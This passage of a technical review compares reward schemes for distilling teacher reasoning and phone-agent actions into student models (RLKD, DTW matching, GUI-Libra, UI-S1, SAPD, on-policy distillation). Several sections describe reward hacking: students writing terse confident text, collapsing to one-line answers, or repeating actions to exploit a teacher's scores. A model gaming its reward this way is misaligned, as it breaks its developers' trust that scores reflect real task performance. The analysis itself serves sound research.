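where the confidence score is 0 if the text contains a word such as "maybe", "probably" or "recheck", and 1 if it doesn't. The other two scores penalise long and repetitive text. A trajectory with one "maybe" can reach at most 0.6, and the threshold was 0.86, so it always failed. The instructions for the repairs forbade such words as well. A reward model trained on these pairs can learn to prefer short, confident text over careful checking. In about four-fifths of the pairs, the poor trajectory also had a wrong answer, so the model probably learned something about errors too. AutoTraj's trajectories averaged 251 tokens, compared with 531 for a student trained on the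 same data without the reward model.

AutoTraj averaged 34.4 on nine benchmarks, compared with 30.3 for the student without the reward model. Most of the gain came from three benchmarks, though Gong and colleagues see it as a clear benefit of scoring trajectories. AutoTraj solved six more of the 30 questions on the 2024 AIME, raising the score from 3.3% to 23.3%, and two more each on the 2025 AIME and AMC 2023. These ten questions account for 86% of the total gain, and scores on the other six benchmarks rose by an average of 0.8 points.

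## RLKD: comparing the structure of the reasoning

MENTOR and ToolRL score tool calls, so they can ignore how a student words its reasoning. But a student that solves a mathematics problem without tools makes no calls to compare. In *RLKD*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025) score the reasoning itself but try to ignore its wording. Their alignment reward depends on whether the student worked on the same sub-problems as the teacher, in the same order.

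Xu and colleagues divide each step of reasoning into choosing a sub-problem, which they call meta-reasoning, and solving it. The teacher could have chosen differently at many points, so its trajectory is one path through a tree of possible solutions. They argue that SFT teaches a student to memorise that path, and they intend RLKD to teach the student to choose between branches. But RLKD's reference also contains only one path, so the student can learn from it which branch the teacher took, but not whether the other branches would have worked.

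### Turning reasoning into steps

DeepSeek-R1, the teacher, writes long and loosely organised reasoning. To make it comparable, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite R1's solutions to mathematics, science, coding and puzzle problems as numbered steps, each with a plan, a question that states the sub-problem, and an answer. DeepSeek-V3 checked the rewrites and returned faulty ones with feedback. Xu and colleagues discarded any that still failed after three more attempts, which left 93,625 examples. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on these examples so that it could do the rewriting during reinforcement learning.

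One example in the paper asks for the maximum of an expression built from the coefficients of a cubic polynomial. The rewritten solution has six steps. The first four express the coefficients in terms of the roots, simplify, find the critical point and calculate the maximum. The fifth checks that a quantity is positive, and the sixth states the maximum again. The reward gives these last two steps as much weight as the earlier ones.

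Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also judges whether the student's steps match the teacher's. It compares the two first steps, then the two second steps, and so on. A matching plan earns 1 point, halved if the questions don't match and halved again if the answers don't. Counting stops at the first mismatched plan, or when either list ends. If $k$ plans match before that point, the reward is

$$R_{\text{structure}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} 2^{-(q_i + a_i)}$$

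where $q_i$ is 1 if the questions at step $i$ don't match and 0 if they do, and $a_i$ is the same for the answers.

### A four-step example

Suppose the problem is to find the smallest value of x² − 6x + 11, and the teacher's solution has these steps.

| Step | Plan | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Differentiate the expression | What is the derivative? | 2x − 6 |
| 2 | Find where the derivative is zero | Which x solves 2x − 6 = 0? | 3 |
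| 3 | Check that this point is a minimum | What sign does the second derivative have? | Positive |
| 4 | Substitute the point back in | What is the value at x = 3? | 2 |

Xu and colleagues sample four rollouts per problem. One student rollout might follow the teacher's steps in different words and score 4. Another might skip the check in step 3 and substitute straight away. It would score 2, because its first two steps match the teacher's and counting stops when its third plan doesn't.

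A third rollout gets x = −3 in step 2 and loses half a point. Its check in step 3 still matches. In step 4 it finds the value at −3 and gets 38. Neither the question nor the answer matches, so the step scores 0.25. The total is 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.75.

The fourth rollout rewrites the expression as (x − 3)² + 2, which immediately gives a smallest value of 2. This solution is correct and shorter, but its first plan is to complete the square, so it receives zero reward.

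The table adds 1 for a correct answer, since RLKD gives correctness and structure equal weight. It leaves out the formatting rewards, which would be the same for all four.

| Rollout | Answer | Structure | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the teacher in other words | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.45 |
| Skips the check | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.04 |
| Makes the sign error | 38 | 2.75 | 2.75 | −0.13 |
| Completes the square | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1.37 |

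GRPO penalizes completing the square about ten times as heavily as the sign error. The judge compares steps by position, so a student that restates the problem first could also lose all its reward for matching steps if the rewriting model counts the restatement as a step.

*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) describes a milder version of this effect. Its reward also favours correct solutions that resemble an expert's, so other correct solutions can get a lower advantage, which the paper calls the intended mechanism. But wrong answers get zero reward and correct answers always get more, whereas RLKD's formula doesn't prevent a wrong answer from scoring higher than a correct one.

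### Results from two starting points

Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter students on 3,200 mathematics problems. The first was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had pretrained on mathematical text. They compared the trained model with Alibaba's instruct model, which starts from the same base and went through SFT on about 2.9 million examples and then reinforcement learning on 66,000. They averaged each score over 64 attempts per question for AIME 2024, eight for GPQA-Diamond (a test of graduate-level science) and four for MATH-500.

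| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.3 | 27.5 | 56.2 |
| Official instruct model | 14.6 | 30.1 | 81.5 |
| RLKD | 21.0 | 32.7 | 73.9 |

The paper's headline claim is that RLKD beats the instruct model on AIME and GPQA-Diamond with roughly 0.1% as many training examples. On MATH-500, RLKD trails by 7.6 points. Xu and colleagues point out that the instruct model's SFT data included the training problems that accompany MATH-500, which may explain some of its lead. The 0.1% figure excludes the 93,625 examples used to train the rewriting model.

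These results don't show how much the structure reward contributed, because no run trained the same base model with outcome rewards alone. Such a run could have done well. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on outcome rewards and reported state-of-the-art performance after 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

The second starting point, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, does have that baseline. It had already gone through SFT on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek. Xu and colleagues trained it with RLKD and, on the same problems, with GRPO and the older PPO, neither of which used a structure reward.

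| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | 52.4 | 50.2 | 93.2 |
| PPO | 52.9 | 50.7 | 94.0 |
| GRPO | 52.3 | 49.8 | 93.7 |
| RLKD | 53.6 | 52.8 | 95.1 |

RLKD's 1.3-point lead over GRPO on AIME could easily be chance, and GRPO leads by 0.4 points in the results over 32 attempts. For single attempts, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points when it retested fixed models on AIME 2024 with different random seeds and 32 attempts per question. Using 64 attempts should reduce this noise somewhat, but a second training run could also give a different result.

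The 3.0-point lead on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence. RLKD also leads on that benchmark with one attempt and with four, and the training problems were all mathematics, so the student may have learned something that transfers to other subjects.

Xu and colleagues put more weight on the share of questions that a student solves at least once in several attempts, which they take as a sign that it has learned to explore branches. With 16 attempts, the distilled student solved 86.7% of the AIME questions after RLKD and 80.0% after GRPO, a difference of two questions. They also report that the student's steps varied more between attempts as RLKD training went on, approaching R1's level of variety. This is reassuring, because rewarding a match with one solution could well have narrowed the student's approaches. However, their diversity plots include only the RLKD student, R1 and the student before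 training, so the extra variety might have come from reinforcement learning in general.

In a separate comparison with SFT, Xu and colleagues chose training problems unlike the test questions. RLKD improved the base model steadily, while SFT on the same data made it worse. This agrees with Deng and colleagues' results for SRL, and suggests that RLKD is safer than SFT for training a student of this size on R1's solutions.

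Xu and colleagues varied the ratio between the structure and correctness weights from 0.2 to 2, and equal weights worked best. They tested this on the same 30 AIME 2024 questions used in their main results. Choosing the best of ten settings on such a small test tends to favor one that scored well partly by chance, so this is weak evidence for equal weights. Choosing the ratio this way may also have raised RLKD's AIME scores a little.

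### Does stopping early prevent reward hacking?

Xu and colleagues say that comparing step by step and stopping at the first mismatch avoids reward hacking. It does prevent the simplest trick, which is to repeat a matched step. The student gains nothing from the repeat because the teacher's next step has a different plan. Repeated text can, however, exploit a judge that scores overall similarity. Steps after the end of the teacher's list also earn nothing.

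A student can still earn reward for plans that it carries out badly. A step with the right plan but the wrong question and answer earns 0.25, so eight such steps earn 2, twice the reward for a correct final answer. Only the length of the shorter list limits the sum. Structure can count for ten times as much as correctness if the teacher took ten steps, but only twice as much if it took two. "Equal weight" therefore has a different effect on each problem. Dividing the sum by the number of steps in the reference would fix this.

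In practice the imbalance may have been smaller. Xu and colleagues plot the structure score during training on an axis from 0.5 to 1.5, which suggests that students matched the equivalent of about one step on average. Accuracy rose along with the structure score over about 100 training steps, so there is no sign that the student was gaming the reward during that time. But a student that matches one step is learning mostly how the teacher begins. On problems where the student never begins as the teacher does, every structure score is 0 and the reward is no denser than an outcome reward.

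Stopping early also makes the judge's mistakes more serious, because one wrong rejection removes the credit for every later step. Suppose all four rollouts follow the teacher perfectly, but the judge wrongly rejects the first plan of one of them. That rollout scores 0 for structure instead of 4, and GRPO gives it an advantage of −1.73. Even if the judge recognises 90% of matching plans, a perfect eight-step solution will score only 5.1 out of 8 on average. A judge that is too lenient could accept a vague plan such as "simplify the expression" as a match for many different steps. The rewriting model might also introduce errors by turning a muddled argument into a clean step.

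Other rewards avoid some of these faults. *StructReward* (2026), which trains models that reason about images, matches the results of steps in order and never credits the same reference step twice. A mismatched step earns nothing, but scoring continues after it. In the example above, a student that skipped the check could still earn credit for the final substitution.

*Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) compares solutions more coarsely. A language model labels each step with one of 20 activities, such as "Apply Theorem" or "Check Validity". The reward, which lies between 0 and 1, combines a score for covering the teacher's activities with a score for not adding others. Completing the square and differentiating could get similar labels, so this reward should penalize a different method less. It should also penalize mistakes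 less, because the labels leave out the content of the steps.

Lee and colleagues also tested each half of their reward alone. Rewarding only coverage made the student's reasoning longer, and rewarding only the absence of extra activities made it shorter. Both versions scored worse than the combined reward. RLKD's reward resembles the coverage half because it doesn't penalize extra steps.

Adding the combined reward to GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average on five tests from 19.9 to 22.5. The largest reported gain came with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that treats each rollout as a single unit. The average on the same five tests rose from 17.2 to 30.7, and over half of that gain came from a Korean university entrance exam, where the student's score rose from 16.7% to 53.3%. The reported average of 32.5 is higher because it covers seven tests instead of five. With PPO, the average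 fell from 22.3 to 20.8.

### Matching steps by dynamic time warping

*Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (Gulluk and Gevaert, 2026) uses a reward that needs no judge during training. The student model answers questions about medical images. A separate model converts each sentence of the student's and the reference's reasoning into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two embeddings indicates how different the sentences are.

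Dynamic time warping (DTW) finds the cheapest way to match the two sequences from start to finish. It keeps the order, but can match several steps in one sequence with a single step in the other. If $d(i,j)$ is the distance between the student's step $i$ and the reference's step $j$, the lowest total cost up to that pair is

$$D(i,j) = d(i,j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

For a student with $n$ steps and a reference with $m$, the reward is $\exp(-D(n,m)/m)$. Suppose the reference has three steps, and the student writes four because it spends two sentences on the second step. If the four matched pairs have distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, then $D(4,3)$ is their total, 1.2, and the reward is exp(−0.4), or 0.67. Under RLKD, the extra step would shift the student's later steps out of position. DTW also gives a student that takes a different route a lower reward instead of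 none.

Gulluk and Gevaert trained a 3-billion-parameter model with SFT and then GRPO, and tested it on six medical datasets. Their references came from a search in which two models proposed reasoning steps and DeepSeek-R1 checked them. The table gives mean accuracy.

| Training | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT | 59.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO with a format reward | 59.4% |
| The same, with a reward for the right answer | 65.9% |
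| The same, with the DTW reward added | 68.9% |

The abstract reports that accuracy rose from 59.8% to 68.9%, but two-thirds of that gain came from the outcome reward. The DTW reward added the other 3.0 points. It raised accuracy on all six datasets, by 1.1 to 4.6 points, so it probably helped. A different alignment method from bioinformatics produced answers of nearly the same quality, which suggests that using DTW specifically matters less than having some comparison with the reference.

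The references sometimes contain poor reasoning. When the question is whether a kidney is visible in one scan, the reference describes the liver and stomach, explains where kidneys usually are, and concludes "No" without saying that they are absent from the scan. The answer is right, but the student earns reward for imitating an argument that lacks its main step. Embeddings may also place "the heart is enlarged" close to "the heart is not enlarged".

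DTW can also reward a student for hardly reasoning at all. *MOSS-ChatV* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a model that answers questions about videos, measuring distance by shared words on a scale from 0 to 1. The student learned to write little more than "Based on the video content, the correct answer is A". DTW adds up the distances between matched sentences, and every sentence must be matched at least once, so the total grows with the number of matches. With a five-sentence reference, a single irrelevant sentence has a total distance of at most 5, while ten relevant sentences, each 0.6 from its match, have a total of at least 6. Gulluk and Gevaert's division by $m$ doesn't remove this incentive, because $m$ is the same for every rollout on a question.

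Tao and colleagues fixed the problem by matching the reference to only the best-matching stretch of the student's reasoning. Response lengths then stabilized. Adding the process reward to GRPO raised accuracy from 84.2% to 86.6% on their own video test and from 65.2% to 67.6% on a general one. GPT-4o judged that the student's reasoning agreed with the student's own answer more often, but rated the reasoning slightly lower for logic and accuracy (7.59 out of 10, down from 7.80).

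### Scoring the reasoning or scoring the actions

The reward from Lee and colleagues added 13.5 points with GSPO, but most of the gains over outcome rewards were only a few points. The scoring also takes more compute than scoring tool calls. For a six-step solution, RLKD may need one rewrite and eighteen judgements per rollout, whereas MENTOR compares two short lists of tool names. The scoring is also less reliable, because a model has to decide whether two plans mean the same thing and can be wrong.

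Scoring only actions also leaves the student free to reason in its own way, much as SRL does by leaving private reasoning unscored. The disadvantage is that a correct action can follow from bad reasoning. None of these experiments compares scoring actions with scoring reasoning on the same task. It seems better to score actions when a program can check them, and to score reasoning text only when it can't. Rewarding visible reasoning can also make it less reliable as evidence of how the model decides, and *StructReward* does not claim that its reward for consistent reasoning avoids this problem.

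## Step-by-step action matching on recorded trajectories

A program can compare taps, scrolls and typed text as easily as tool calls, so scoring actions also suits agents that operate phones and computers. Such an agent receives an instruction and a screenshot, outputs one action, and then receives the next screenshot. Practising on live apps is slow because every attempt needs a running phone emulator or browser, and a developer has to write a check for whether each task succeeded. Recordings of completed tasks are much easier to get, so developers often train students on them without running the apps. AndroidControl, a public collection of such recordings, has about 75,000 steps from 14,000 trajectories on Android phones.

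### Comparing the student's action with the recorded one

For each recorded step, the program shows the student the instruction, the screenshot and the demonstrator's earlier actions. The student proposes an action, and the program compares it with what the demonstrator did next. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires the type of action to match and a tap to land inside the box around the button that the demonstrator tapped. It also accepts typed text if its word overlap with the demonstrator's text is above 0.5.

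Some benchmarks use looser rules. *SpiritSight Agent* (2025) describes one in which two taps match if they are no more than 14% of the screen distance apart. Two scrolls match if they run along the same axis, so scrolling up matches scrolling down.

GRPO compares several actions the student proposes for the same screen, without executing any of them. Training then moves on to another recorded step. SRL does much the same with the steps of a written solution.

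### Several valid actions, one recorded

A user can often delete an alarm either by long-pressing it in the list or by opening its edit sheet. In *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of rewarding only one such route. They trained a 4-billion-parameter student in simulated phone apps and rewarded it only if it completed the task by the reference route.

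In one group of eight rollouts, seven deleted the alarm, each in three actions. Six used the edit sheet, and one used the long press, which was the reference route. The long-press rollout got an advantage of 2.475, and the other six successful rollouts got −0.354. The eighth rollout failed, and since its reward was also 0, GRPO's formula gives it the same −0.354. If the program had only checked whether the alarm was gone, all seven successful rollouts would have got 0.354 and the failed one −2.475.

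The untrained model completed 180 of 465 test episodes. Training with a reward for any successful route raised this to 240, but training with the single-route reward raised it to only 191. Both students practised in the live apps, so missing screens can't explain the difference. Some of it may be due to sparseness, because the single-route reward gave credit only for a whole route, whereas step-by-step matching can give credit at every step.

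Yang and colleagues call such rewards partially verifiable because a match shows that the action was valid, but an action that doesn't match may also be valid. Even a match is unreliable when the recording is wrong, and they found errors in roughly 20% of AndroidControl's action types and coordinates.

They shrink the negative advantages on screens where few of the student's proposals match. This raised a 4-billion-parameter student's success rate from 39.1% to 42.6% on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 live tasks in 20 Android apps. The gain is about four tasks, and the method is sensitive to its settings. A low match rate can also mean that the student is wrong, in which case shrinking the negative advantages slows its correction.

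*LiteGUI* (2026) instead scores the student against a human-checked set of valid actions for each screen. This addresses the problem directly but needs more labelling. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) grades a click by its effect, which requires an interface that can run.

### Screens the demonstrator never reached

Like SRL, this training causes exposure bias, because the student practises only on states that the demonstrator reached. Suppose the demonstrator opens the clock app, taps the alarm tab and deletes an alarm. In live use, the student taps the timer tab by mistake. It never learned from the training examples how to go back, so it may tap where the alarm would have been and start a timer.

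*UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that training prompts differ from live ones even if the student makes no mistakes, because live prompts contain the student's own actions and reasoning instead of the demonstrator's actions.

Small error rates greatly reduce the chance of completing a long task. If a student matches the demonstrator at 95% of steps, its chance of matching all 20 steps of a task is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, assuming errors are independent and it can't recover from them. If half of its mismatches are valid alternatives, it takes a valid action 97.5% of the time, and its chance of success rises to about 60%. Being able to recover from errors would raise it further. But the 95% was measured on the demonstrator's screens, and the student may be much less accurate on the screens it must recover from after an error.

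Yang and colleagues combine the two problems in a lower bound on live success:

$$J \geq 1 - H \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \eta)$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $M$ is the match rate on recordings, and $\eta$ is the probability of a valid action that differs from the recorded one. $C$, which is at least 1, measures how much more often some screen comes up for the student than in the recordings. With 20 steps, $M$ at 0.95 and $\eta$ at 0.025, the bound guarantees 50% success if $C$ is 1 but gives no guarantee if $C$ is 2. The theorem also assumes that the student never reaches a screen missing from the recordings, so it doesn't cover the timer-tab mistake. The bound is more useful for explaining what can go wrong than for predicting a success rate.

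### Giving the student one small step at a time

*K2-Agent* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models. A 72-billion-parameter planner takes the screen as input and writes the next subgoal, such as swiping up to find the Contacts app. A 7-billion-parameter executor turns the subgoal into one action. Training changes only the executor. The planner relies on notes for each type of task, which it drafts from a single demonstration and revises after failed attempts.

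The executor's matching reward is 1 if the action has the same type as the demonstrator's and its coordinates are close enough, and 0 otherwise. Typed text must match exactly. A correctly formatted output earns another 1.

This design avoids much of the difficulty of action matching. When the subgoal is to swipe up, for example, few other actions are valid. Wu and colleagues also removed ambiguous steps by hand, which left 606 training examples. The executor's input doesn't include earlier actions, so there is no history that could differ between training and live use. After a mistake, the planner can write a different subgoal based on the new screen.

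On hard examples, all eight of the executor's attempts may still fail. The program therefore adds some of the demonstrator's actions to the prompt, and the number depends on difficulty:

$$l = L \cdot \max\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{k}{K}\right) \cdot \tanh\left(\frac{d}{T}\right)$$

$L$ is the length of the demonstration, $k$ the current training step, and $d$ the share of attempts that failed to match. Wu and colleagues set $K$ to 1,000 and $T$ to 0.5, and the program rounds $l$ down. For a ten-step demonstration at the start of training, the executor's prompt includes nine actions if all eight attempts failed and four if two failed. Halfway through training, these numbers fall to four and two, and by the end the prompt includes none.

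The program always counts these actions from the start of the demonstration, and nothing in the formula prevents them from including the answer. If the executor is working on step 4 and gets nine actions, the fourth is the answer. The executor could then earn full reward by copying it from the prompt, without learning to find it on the screen, though the shrinking prefix should limit this problem.

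K2-Agent completed 76.1% of AndroidWorld's tasks, averaged over three runs. Most of the improvement came from the planner's notes:

| Configuration | AndroidWorld success |
|---|---|
| One model, no notes | 35.3% |
| One model with the notes | 58.6% |
| Planner, and executor trained by SFT | 62.0% |
| Planner, and executor trained by GRPO on the matching reward | 68.9% |
| The same, with added demonstrations and balanced batches | 76.1% |

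The matching reward improved on SFT by 6.9 points, or eight tasks. Adding demonstrations and balancing the batches across error types gave another 7.2 points. However, the training examples came from the same types of task as the test, with different names and values. On ScreenSpot-v2, a test of finding buttons and other elements in unfamiliar interfaces, the executor scored 91.3%. Lu and colleagues measured 89.0% for the same base model without training, so training probably added little on this test.

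### Continuing after a mismatch

Lu and colleagues use a single model and make training on recordings more like live use. In their semi-online training, the student works through a whole recorded task with its own earlier reasoning and actions in the prompt. As long as its actions match the demonstrator's, the program shows it the next recorded screen. After a mismatch, the recording has no screenshot of what would have happened, so the program replaces the student's action with the demonstrator's and lets the student continue from the next recorded screen. The main runs allow one such replacement per rollout, and a second mismatch ends the attempt.

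Each step earns 0.1 for correct format, plus 0.4 for the right type of action and 0.5 for an exact match. A step also gets credit for the steps after it, up to and including the first mismatch, with the weight halving at each step. If a student matches three steps and then taps the wrong place, the fourth step earns 0.5, and the first step's return is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 × 0.5, or about 1.81. If the wrong tap came at the second step, the first step's return would be 1.25.

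Lu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in several ways on the same dataset. The first column below gives its accuracy on single recorded steps from AndroidControl, and the other columns give its success on tasks it had to carry out.

| Training | Recorded steps | AndroidWorld | AITW-Gen | AITW-Web | MiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 14.9 | 50.5 | 28.8 | 54.0 |
| SFT | 56.1 | 21.7 | 58.9 | 28.5 | 46.7 |
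| Ordinary matching on recordings | 59.0 | 15.7 | 54.6 | 19.8 | 53.3 |
| Semi-online | 66.8 | 30.4 | 70.2 | 36.3 | 57.6 |
| SFT, then semi-online | 68.2 | 34.0 | 74.3 | 40.2 | 60.9 |

Ordinary matching raised the student's accuracy on recorded steps by 6.3 points, but the student solved only about one more AndroidWorld task and got worse at web tasks. Semi-online training doubled AndroidWorld success. The abstract reports a smaller gain of 12 points for the full method because it compares the method's score of 34.0% with a base score of 22.0% from a different prompt.

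It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from letting the student read its own history. Semi-online training also did better on recorded steps with the demonstrator's history, which is what ordinary matching trains for, so it seems to have been a better training method in general. One likely reason is that it gives actions credit for later steps. With this credit, a semi-online student got through 27.9% of the average recorded task before its first mismatch, compared with 22.2% without it.

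Patching also raised AndroidWorld success, from 30.0% without patches to 34.0% with one, when training used 1,000 samples. These patches contained only the demonstrator's action. When another model also wrote reasoning for the action, success fell to 24.6%, perhaps because the student then had to continue from reasoning unlike its own.

Semi-online training still has the problem of missing screens, because every screenshot comes from the recording. A student that opens the timer tab never sees the timer and never practises going back. The method also treats valid alternatives as mismatches. *SOLAR-RL* (2026) builds on it by using the outcome of the whole task when assigning credit to individual steps.

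### SAPD: scoring actions that nobody executes

In *SAPD*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also train on recordings without an environment, but they don't compare the student's action with the recorded one. A 1.5-billion-parameter student reads a recorded history and writes eight possible responses, and a 3-billion-parameter teacher scores them. The text-based tasks are household chores in ALFWorld, shopping in WebShop, and questions that require a search tool.

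The score for response $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{k} \left[\log \pi_T(y_{i,k}) - \log \pi_S(y_{i,k})\right], \qquad A_i = s_i - \text{mean}(s_1, \dots, s_8)$$

where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to each token, and $k$ runs over the tokens of the action but not the reasoning. The sum is the logarithm of how many times more likely the teacher is than the student to write that action after the same reasoning.

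Suppose there are only three responses. The teacher gives "open drawer 1" a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.2, so its score is log 2, or 0.69. Both give "look" 0.3, for a score of 0. The teacher gives "go to shelf 2" 0.1 and the student gives it 0.4, for a score of −1.39. Subtracting the mean score of −0.23 gives advantages of 0.92, 0.23 and −1.16. A valid action can score well under this method even if the recorded agent took a different action.

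If an unfamiliar history shifts the teacher's scores for all the responses by the same amount, subtracting the mean removes the error. Subtracting the mean doesn't help if the teacher ranks the responses wrongly. Diao and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so trivial differences between responses don't produce full-sized updates. SRL needed a filter to prevent such updates. Diao and colleagues also use the teacher's score for each token, with a smaller weight.

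Diao and colleagues warn of a form of reward hacking they call supervision hacking, in which, for example, a student repeats the same action over and over. They don't explain why a teacher would score this highly, but language models often give high probability to text that has just appeared in their context. Comparing responses with each other doesn't reliably prevent supervision hacking, because the same teacher scores them all.

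They therefore add two rule-based rewards. One penalizes an action that is identical to the previous action in the recorded history, and the other penalizes missing or incomplete format tags. Neither rule needs an environment. But the repetition rule is crude. A student could avoid the penalty by alternating between two useless actions, and the rule would penalize scrolling down twice on a phone to reach the end of a list.

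| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 90.6 | 51.6 | 37.0 |
| GRPO in the live environment | 72.8 | 56.8 | 37.7 |
| SAPD, teacher trained by SFT | 96.6 | 59.4 | 38.8 |
| The same, without the rules | 95.3 | 55.2 | 38.3 |
| SAPD, teacher trained by GRPO | 69.3 | 53.4 | 41.3 |
| The same, without the rules | 62.0 | 52.1 | 40.7 |

Removing the rules lowered every score, with the largest drop on ALFWorld with the GRPO-trained teacher. Diao and colleagues removed both rules together, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop was due to repeated actions and how much to bad formatting.

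SAPD's results depend heavily on whether the teacher suits the recordings. On ALFWorld, the student with the GRPO-trained teacher scored 21 points lower than one that only copied the recordings. On WebShop, the GRPO-trained teacher produced a weaker student than the other teacher did, even though it scored higher itself (64.8% against 59.7%). The recordings came from the SFT data, so the GRPO-trained teacher had to work from histories unlike its own. When Diao and colleagues replaced them with that teacher's own trajectories, the student's WebShop score rose from 53.4% to 70.8%, but collecting those trajectories requires a live environment.

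Each SAPD training step was 4.7 to 12.4 times faster than in a version with live practice. The student also forgot much less than with SFT. After training on shopping, household tasks and search in turn, the SAPD student still scored 50.8% on WebShop, while the SFT student had fallen from 51.6% to 2.3%. But Diao and colleagues acknowledge that SAPD can't teach the student about situations missing from the recordings.

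### Do matching scores predict live success?

The share of tasks that a student matches from start to finish usually underestimates its live success. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) cites an agent that scored 12% on recordings and 36% live. In a small example from *BacktrackAgent* (2025), three trajectories complete their tasks, but none matches its recording exactly. *UItron* (2025) adds that an agent can recover from mistakes in a live task, whereas one mismatch on a recording fails the whole task.

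Low scores could still be useful if they ranked students correctly. Lu and colleagues compared several models' scores on recordings with their success on AndroidWorld, and Yang and colleagues did the same for checkpoints saved during their own training runs. The first three correlations below are square roots of the published R² values.

| Score on recordings | What varied | Correlation with AndroidWorld |
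|---|---|---|
| GUI Odyssey, single steps | Models | 0.63 |
| AndroidControl, single steps | Models | 0.69 |
| AndroidControl, student's own history | Models | 0.97 |
| AndroidControl, single steps | Checkpoints, no drift penalty | 0.63 |
| AndroidControl, single steps | Checkpoints, with drift penalty | 0.89 |

Single-step scores can be badly misleading when used to compare models that were trained differently. AgentCPM-GUI-8B matched 69.2% of the steps in AndroidControl and UI-S1-7B matched 68.2%, but AgentCPM-GUI-8B completed 16.4% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, while UI-S1-7B completed 34.0%.

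The 0.97 is for Lu and colleagues' own measure, which keeps the student's outputs in the prompt and stops at the first mismatch. This measure penalizes valid alternatives at least as much as the single-step scores do, so using the student's own history may matter more for ranking models than accepting valid alternatives does. However, the comparison covers only a few models, including those that Lu and colleagues trained with similar rollouts.

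The drift penalty in the last row is the usual GRPO term that keeps the student close to an earlier copy of itself. Without it, Yang and colleagues saw the matching reward keep rising while performance fell on both recorded and live tasks. Training on recordings with the penalty raised a 3-billion-parameter student from 13.0% to 25.2% on AndroidWorld, compared with 21.7% without it. Ordinary matching can therefore produce a larger live gain than the tiny one in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

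Recorded tests may also be more informative when they accept more than one action per step. *OpenCUA* (2025) introduces such a test and finds a clear relationship between its scores and live success within 15 steps. The relationship follows a power law, as it would if success depended on getting a fixed number of independent steps right.

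## A teacher that scores every token the student writes

SAPD scores a student's proposed actions with a teacher's probabilities, but the history before each proposal still comes from a recording. In on-policy distillation, the student attempts the whole task by itself, so the history consists of its own actions. The teacher then scores every token the student wrote by the probability the teacher would have given it at that point.

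### From probabilities to advantages

The advantage of the student's token $y_t$ is

$$a_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, $x$ is the prompt, and $y_{<t}$ is everything the student has written so far. The token becomes more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

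Suppose the student is solving 3x − 7 = 29. It has reached 3x = 36 and now writes "x = 13" as three tokens.

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| = | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 13 | 0.50 | 0.01 | −3.91 |

Nearly all of the penalty falls on the wrong number. If the student gave "12" a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gave it 0.9, writing "12" would have earned 1.10. SRL's text comparison scored the step with the wrong number 0.83 out of 1.

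The student can also depart from the teacher's usual wording. If it writes "12" to begin "12 = x", and the token has probability 0.05 under the student and 0.04 under the teacher, the advantage is only −0.22. But if the teacher rarely starts that way and gives the token a probability of 0.001, the advantage is −3.91, the same as for the wrong number. The teacher's probabilities reflect its usual wording as well as its estimate of what is correct.

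At any position, the average advantage over all the tokens the student might write is

$$\sum_v \pi_S(v) \log \frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)} = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is never negative, so this average is at most 0, and it reaches 0 only when the two models give every token the same probability. In practice, most sampled tokens receive a negative advantage, as *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports for the start of training.

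### Benefits and requirements

The student continues from its own text, so it gets feedback on its own mistakes. For example, if a phone agent opened the timer tab by mistake, the teacher would score what the agent did next.

The method also needs no answer key and no group of rollouts, so the advantage doesn't vanish when every attempt fails. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, found that one rollout on each of many problems gave better final accuracy than two or eight rollouts on each of fewer problems, for the same total compute.

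In exchange, the teacher has to run throughout training. It generates no text and needs only one pass over each finished attempt, but the developer must have access to its token probabilities. Text from a commercial model, which is enough for SRL or MENTOR, is not enough for this method.

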